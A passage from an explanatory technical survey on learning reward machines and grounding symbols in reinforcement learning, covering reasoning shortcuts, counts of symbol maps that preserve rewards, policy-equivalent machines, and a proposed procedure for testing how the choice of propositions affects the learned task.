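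With a single task, such sparse rewards can leave a *reasoning shortcut*, a wrong assignment of symbols that still predicts the rewards correctly. Pannacci and colleagues reduce this risk by using many tasks instead of the more frequent rewards that Umili and colleagues needed. For example, when an agent succeeds at visiting the pickaxe, lava and door in any order, its last observation could be any of the three, but when it succeeds at "egg, then door", the last observation must be the door.

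The tests used a grid world with images as raw states and a new layout in every episode. The grounder became accurate within a million steps, about 5% of a full training run. Agents using it then did almost exactly as well as agents given the true labelling function. On tasks with an item to avoid, the two groups' average scores were 0.990 and 0.992 out of 1, while an earlier method that also lacked the labelling function scored 0.031.

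In a second environment, with continuous movement among colored zones, the grounder was over 95% accurate. The agents completed nearly all tasks that only required visiting zones, but failed when they also had to avoid one. Agents with the true labels failed at those tasks too, so better propositions would not have been enough to fix this.

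## Does learning the propositions remove the prior or move it?

Learning the propositions moves the prior. A learner that builds its own labelling no longer depends on a designer's list, but many labellings fit any set of records, so the method still needs a way to choose among them. In the published methods, the choice depends on caps, formula templates, a neural network or the variables a programmer put into the raw state.

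### What the learners still take as given

| Learner | Settled before learning starts |
|---|---|
| Christoffersen and colleagues | Each pair of raw state and action is its own letter; penalties on states and transitions; a cap on states |
| Hyde and Santos | Each raw step is its own letter; the machine never returns to a state it has left |
| Krug and Neider, template version | Guards are boxes over the components of the raw state; a fixed number of boxes per machine state |
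| Shehab and colleagues, 2026 method | Caps on machine states and labels; one label per raw state |
| Dewidar and Umili | Five symbols; five or 30 machine states; a network that picks the symbol from the current raw state |

Too few symbols exclude tasks, just as a single "coffee" label excluded the task of fetching only the good coffee. Dewidar and Umili supplied the true number, so their tests don't show what a wrong number would do. Too many symbols do less harm. Shehab and colleagues note that one can always allow as many labels as there are raw states. In their patrol task, a fifth label would let the solver split any one of the four rooms in two. Each room's four cells can be divided into two groups in seven ways, so this adds 28 groupings (a calculation not in the paper). If both halves of a room have the same transitions, the task is unchanged.

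Templates can also exclude tasks, and which ones depends on how the simulator stores the raw state. The light with two switches shows this, although Krug and Neider did not use that example. Suppose the raw state has one component for each switch, with 0 for down and 1 for up. Their solver must cover every recorded step with exactly one guard, and each guard comes from a box or the outside of a box. Once the records include all four switch positions, "reach p" needs two templates, one for the positions with the downstairs switch up and one for the rest. "Reach q", the intended task, must give a reward at (1, 0) and (0, 1). Any box that contains both of these positions also contains the other two, so each position needs its own template, four in all.

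A user who allows two or three templates per machine state has therefore excluded the intended task without knowing it. With four templates, both tasks have one-state machines and count as equally simple. If the simulator stores the light and the upstairs switch instead of the two switches, the numbers swap and "reach p" needs four templates. Nobody wrote a list of propositions in either case, but the programmer's choice of state variables had the same effect as writing one.

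A neural learner's design and training determine which symbol it assigns to an image or position that the agent never visited, because the loss leaves that choice open. Umili and colleagues used three fully connected layers for positions and a small convolutional network for images. Such networks usually treat similar inputs alike, so an unvisited square between two coffee squares would probably count as coffee too, as it did when rectangles described the labelling function.

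### Why the labelling needs some limit

All five learners keep the labelling memoryless. Machine size can distinguish tasks only if something restricts the labels. If labels could depend on the whole history, one label could mean "a reward is due now", and a one-state machine would fit every task. Krug and Neider describe an earlier proposal by Zhou and Li that comes close to this, because its guards and rewards can depend on the entire trajectory. They remark that, with suitable reward functions, the proposal would not need a machine at all.

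Requiring labels to be memoryless is a useful restriction in the patrol grid, where a cell doesn't show which rooms the robot has visited. It restricts much less when the raw state already records the past, as the coffee-and-mail robot's does with the flags has-coffee and has-mail. Of the 16 combinations of place and flags, 12 can occur (the robot is never at the coffee machine without coffee, for example), and the two training episodes visit six of these. A joint learner can give one label to the office with both items, another to the other five visited states, and any labels to the six unvisited ones.

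That leaves 2⁶ = 64 labellings, and each fits the data with two labels and a one-state machine. The resulting tasks include fetching coffee, which is intended, fetching mail, which is not, fetching both, and odd ones such as returning to the corridor with coffee. Learning the labels has removed the bias toward mail that the tray sensor introduced, but all 64 labellings tie on the number of machine states, so the solver's search order would decide between them. Penalizing each labelling by its length in bits would break the tie, but the result would then depend on the language used to describe the labelling.

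### Reasoning shortcuts

More data would rule out many of the 64 labellings, but some ambiguities remain however much data the learner has. These are easiest to count when the designer knows the machine and lacks only the grounder.

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) reviews reasoning shortcuts in systems that combine neural networks with logical rules. Its main example is a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. The rule treats the two alike, so a network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights still decides correctly every time whether to stop. Even training data with every combination of lights and pedestrians would not expose the mistake.

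Umili and colleagues define a version that depends only on the machine. Let P be the set of symbols, and let α be a map that sends each symbol in P to some symbol in P. Write α(x) for the string that results from applying α to every symbol of a string x. The map is an *unremovable reasoning shortcut* if it changes at least one symbol and

output of the machine on α(x) = output of the machine on x, for every string x,

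where "output" means the whole sequence of rewards. A network that confuses symbols in this way predicts every reward correctly, whatever episodes it trains on.

Their grid world has five symbols, which we can call a, b, c and d for the items and e for an empty cell. Each symbol can go to any of five, so there are 5⁵ = 3,125 maps. Two of their tasks show how to count the ones that work:

- **Visit a and b in any order.** The symbols c, d and e never change the machine's state. The map can send each of them to any of the three, which gives 3³ = 27 choices, but not to a or b, which would count as progress. It can also swap a and b, because the order doesn't matter. It cannot send both to a, because the machine would then never finish. The total is 2 · 27 = 54.
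- **Visit a, then b.** Swapping a and b would now reverse the required order, so both must stay fixed. Only the 27 choices for c, d and e remain.

These totals match the published ones. Both include the identity map, which changes nothing, so the tasks have 53 and 26 actual shortcuts.

Of the 27 choices for c, d and e, only six rename the symbols, and the other 21 merge at least two of them. As with the coarsest sufficient labelling, the rewards for visiting a and b carry no information about how a gem differs from an empty floor, so no amount of data from that task can teach a network the difference.

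#### Finding the shortcuts by computer

The definition covers infinitely many strings, so a program cannot test them all. The algorithm used by Umili and colleagues starts with all 3,125 candidate maps and tests each on the strings of length one. It discards any map that changes the output on any string, since a map that fails on a short string cannot work for all longer ones. For each surviving map, it extends the strings by one symbol and tests again.

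It skips extensions that cannot reveal anything new. This happens when both the original string and its mapped version have reached machine states that no symbol can leave, or when the extra symbol leaves the machine in the same state on both strings. Eventually there are no strings left to extend, and the remaining maps preserve the output on every string.

The table gives the published averages for two groups of four tasks.

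| Tasks | Maps that preserve the output | Search time | Time for brute force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items to visit only | 27.3 | 0.6 s | 434.6 s |
| Items to visit and items to avoid | 6 | 0.2 s | 399.7 s |

The counts for single tasks range from 4 to 54. Including items to avoid lowers the count because there is then a reason to treat c differently from an empty cell.

Several tasks together can allow fewer maps than any one of them alone. "Visit a, b and c in any order" allows 24 maps, and "visit a, then b, and avoid c and d" allows four. Only the identity map is allowed by both (a calculation from the definitions, not a published result). The second task fixes a, b and e, so c and d can be confused only with each other, and the first task rules out that confusion. This helps to explain why Pannacci and colleagues could ground symbols with sparse rewards once they trained on many formulas.

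A low count doesn't make the symbols easy to learn. *Neural Reward Machines* suggests that grounding gets easier as tasks become more demanding, because fewer shortcuts survive. *Time to Reason* (2026) tested three methods that learn symbols from a known temporal formula. Their accuracy was nearly perfect with two classes of symbol but fell as the number grew to eight. The number of possible maps rises from 4 to about 16.8 million over that range, so a network can get stuck on far more wrong maps, even if the data would eventually exclude them. The accuracy of two purely neural methods without the formula fell towards random guessing.

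### Which wrong maps matter later

If a method learns both the machine and the grounder, it can rename its symbols and change the labels on the machine's transitions to match. With five symbols, there are 5! = 120 such renamings. They all define the same task over raw states, so they give the same rewards in every environment. The 36 solutions that Shehab and colleagues found for the patrol task were all harmless renamings of this kind.

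An unremovable shortcut is also harmless in a new building, as long as the machine stays the same and the network confuses the same symbols there. It causes errors when someone reuses the grounder with a different machine. If the network has swapped a and b, an agent with the new task "a, then b" will visit b first. Marconato and colleagues give a more dangerous case, in which engineers put a network that confuses pedestrians with red lights into an ambulance. The new rules allow the ambulance to cross a red light in an emergency, so it drives on when there are pedestrians in the road.

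Other wrong maps fit only the training episodes, so they can fail in a new environment even though the task is the same. For example, the coffee-and-mail robot might have the correct machine, "coffee, then office", but a network that outputs "coffee" when the robot is in the mailroom. In the building with one-way doors, every successful route passes through both rooms, so the predicted rewards are right. In a building where the robot can reach the mailroom directly, the same machine and network reward it for bringing mail. One training episode with mail and no coffee would have exposed this error, whereas no episode can expose an unremovable shortcut.

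Marconato and colleagues list four things that determine whether shortcuts arise: the structure of the rules, the coverage of the training data, the set of functions the network can learn, and the loss. Labelling some symbols by hand is one remedy, but they consider finding effective remedies that don't require much labelling an open problem.

### What behaviour reveals when the propositions are known

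Supplying the right propositions does not remove all ambiguity either. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025), the first version of *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies*, studies a learner that knows the labelling function and sees an expert's behaviour but never a reward. The expert maximises its expected discounted reward plus a bonus for keeping its actions random, and this bonus makes its best policy unique.

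The learner observes the probability that the expert takes each action in each raw state after each possible sequence of labels. Two machines are *policy-equivalent* if they lead the expert to the same probabilities everywhere, so the learner cannot tell them apart from the expert's behaviour. For example, adding 5 to every reward in a task that never ends changes none of the expert's choices.

By the main theorem, this is the only ambiguity left. If the true machine has at most u_max states, and the learner knows the expert's behaviour after all label sequences of up to |S| · u_max² steps, the algorithm returns a machine that is policy-equivalent to the true one. The 2026 result for unknown labels has the same bound.

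In the patrol task with known labels, sequences of up to six steps were enough to identify the machine, and the solver found six machines that differed only in the names of their states. The length needed depends on the environment. When the 2025 experiments put a hallway between the rooms, the robot had to produce A, hallway, B, hallway, C to reach the machine state that A, B, C had reached before, so the learner needed longer sequences.

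One example shows how much a policy-equivalent machine can differ from the original. A robot stacks blocks, first in arrangement a and then in arrangement b, and should avoid arrangement d. If it succeeds, it earns 1 on every step forever. If it passes through d, it gets 0.2 once and then nothing. After either outcome its actions no longer affect its rewards, so it acts at random, and its behavior after success looks the same as after failure. The solver found more than 1,000 consistent machines (before assigning rewards) with a cap of four machine states, but with a cap of three it found only one, not counting renamed copies, which was smaller than the true machine.

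Three states are enough because a single reward can replace a stream of rewards. This explanation is derived here, not taken from the paper. The discount factor was 0.9, so a reward of 1 per step forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. A machine that gives 10 at success, 0.2 at d and nothing afterwards can use the same final state for both outcomes and still produce the same behaviour. With a discount factor of 0.5, however, the stream would be worth only 2, and an agent trained on the smaller machine would take longer detours to avoid d than the original task justifies. Choosing the smallest machine therefore replaces the true task with one that matches it only under the conditions of the demonstration.

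### A procedure for checking dependence on the vocabulary

A designer can test whether the choice of propositions affected the learned task. The following procedure is not from a published paper, but it combines existing parts:

1. Record the raw states, actions and rewards once. Label the records with several vocabularies that all seem sufficient, and drop any vocabulary under which two episodes have the same labels but different rewards.
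2. For each vocabulary, find every smallest consistent machine. The 2025 experiments of Shehab and colleagues did this by forbidding each solution that the solver found and running it again.
3. Take two of these machines, with m and n states, and run both on the same raw states, each through its own labelling function. Search for the shortest possible raw trace on which they give different rewards or only one of them ends the episode.
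4. Find out the correct reward for that trace, either by having the agent carry it out while the environment still gives rewards or by asking the designer. Add the trace to the records and start again from step 2.

The search in step 3 is finite. There are at most |S| · m · n combinations of a raw state and a state of each machine, so if the machines disagree at all, they disagree within that many steps. The 2026 method of Shehab and colleagues uses the same loop-cutting argument to bound the length of histories.

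For the coffee-and-mail robots, the smallest machines are "office ∧ has-coffee" with the cup sensor and "office ∧ has-mail" with the tray sensor. There are 16 raw states and one state per machine, so the search needs to look at most 16 steps ahead. In the training building, the one-way doors make both machines give the same reward on every possible route, so the search has to use a model of the building where the robot will work. There the rewards differ after two moves, when the robot goes from the corridor to the mailroom and then to the office. The designer says this route should earn 0, which rules out the tray-sensor machine.

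The tray-sensor learner now needs two states, because the label {has-mail, office} has appeared with both rewards. If it counts rules to break ties, as ISA does, it returns "at-machine, then office". This is the coffee task, so the two robots agree and the procedure stops. If it counts only states, other two-state machines also fit, including the one that requires both items and one that checks whether the tray has held mail for an even number of steps. The procedure would then need answers to more questions, such as what the robot should earn for bringing coffee without mail.

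Those extra questions can be valuable. A designer who wanted both items would also have said that mail alone earns 0. With rules as the tie-breaker, the procedure would stop at the coffee task and never ask about coffee alone, because the task with both items is larger under every vocabulary. Keeping machines slightly larger than the smallest would catch this case but leave more candidates to compare. Their number can grow quickly, as in the blocks example with its 1,000 machines.

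The procedure also misses any distinction that the raw state doesn't record. If the designer wants hot coffee and no variable in the simulator stores the temperature, all the vocabularies can lead to the same wrong task. Step 3 needs a list of raw states and the possible moves between them, which is easy to get for a small grid but not for a robot with a camera. For such a robot, a designer could compare the machines on sampled episodes, but the machines might still disagree on episodes outside the sample.
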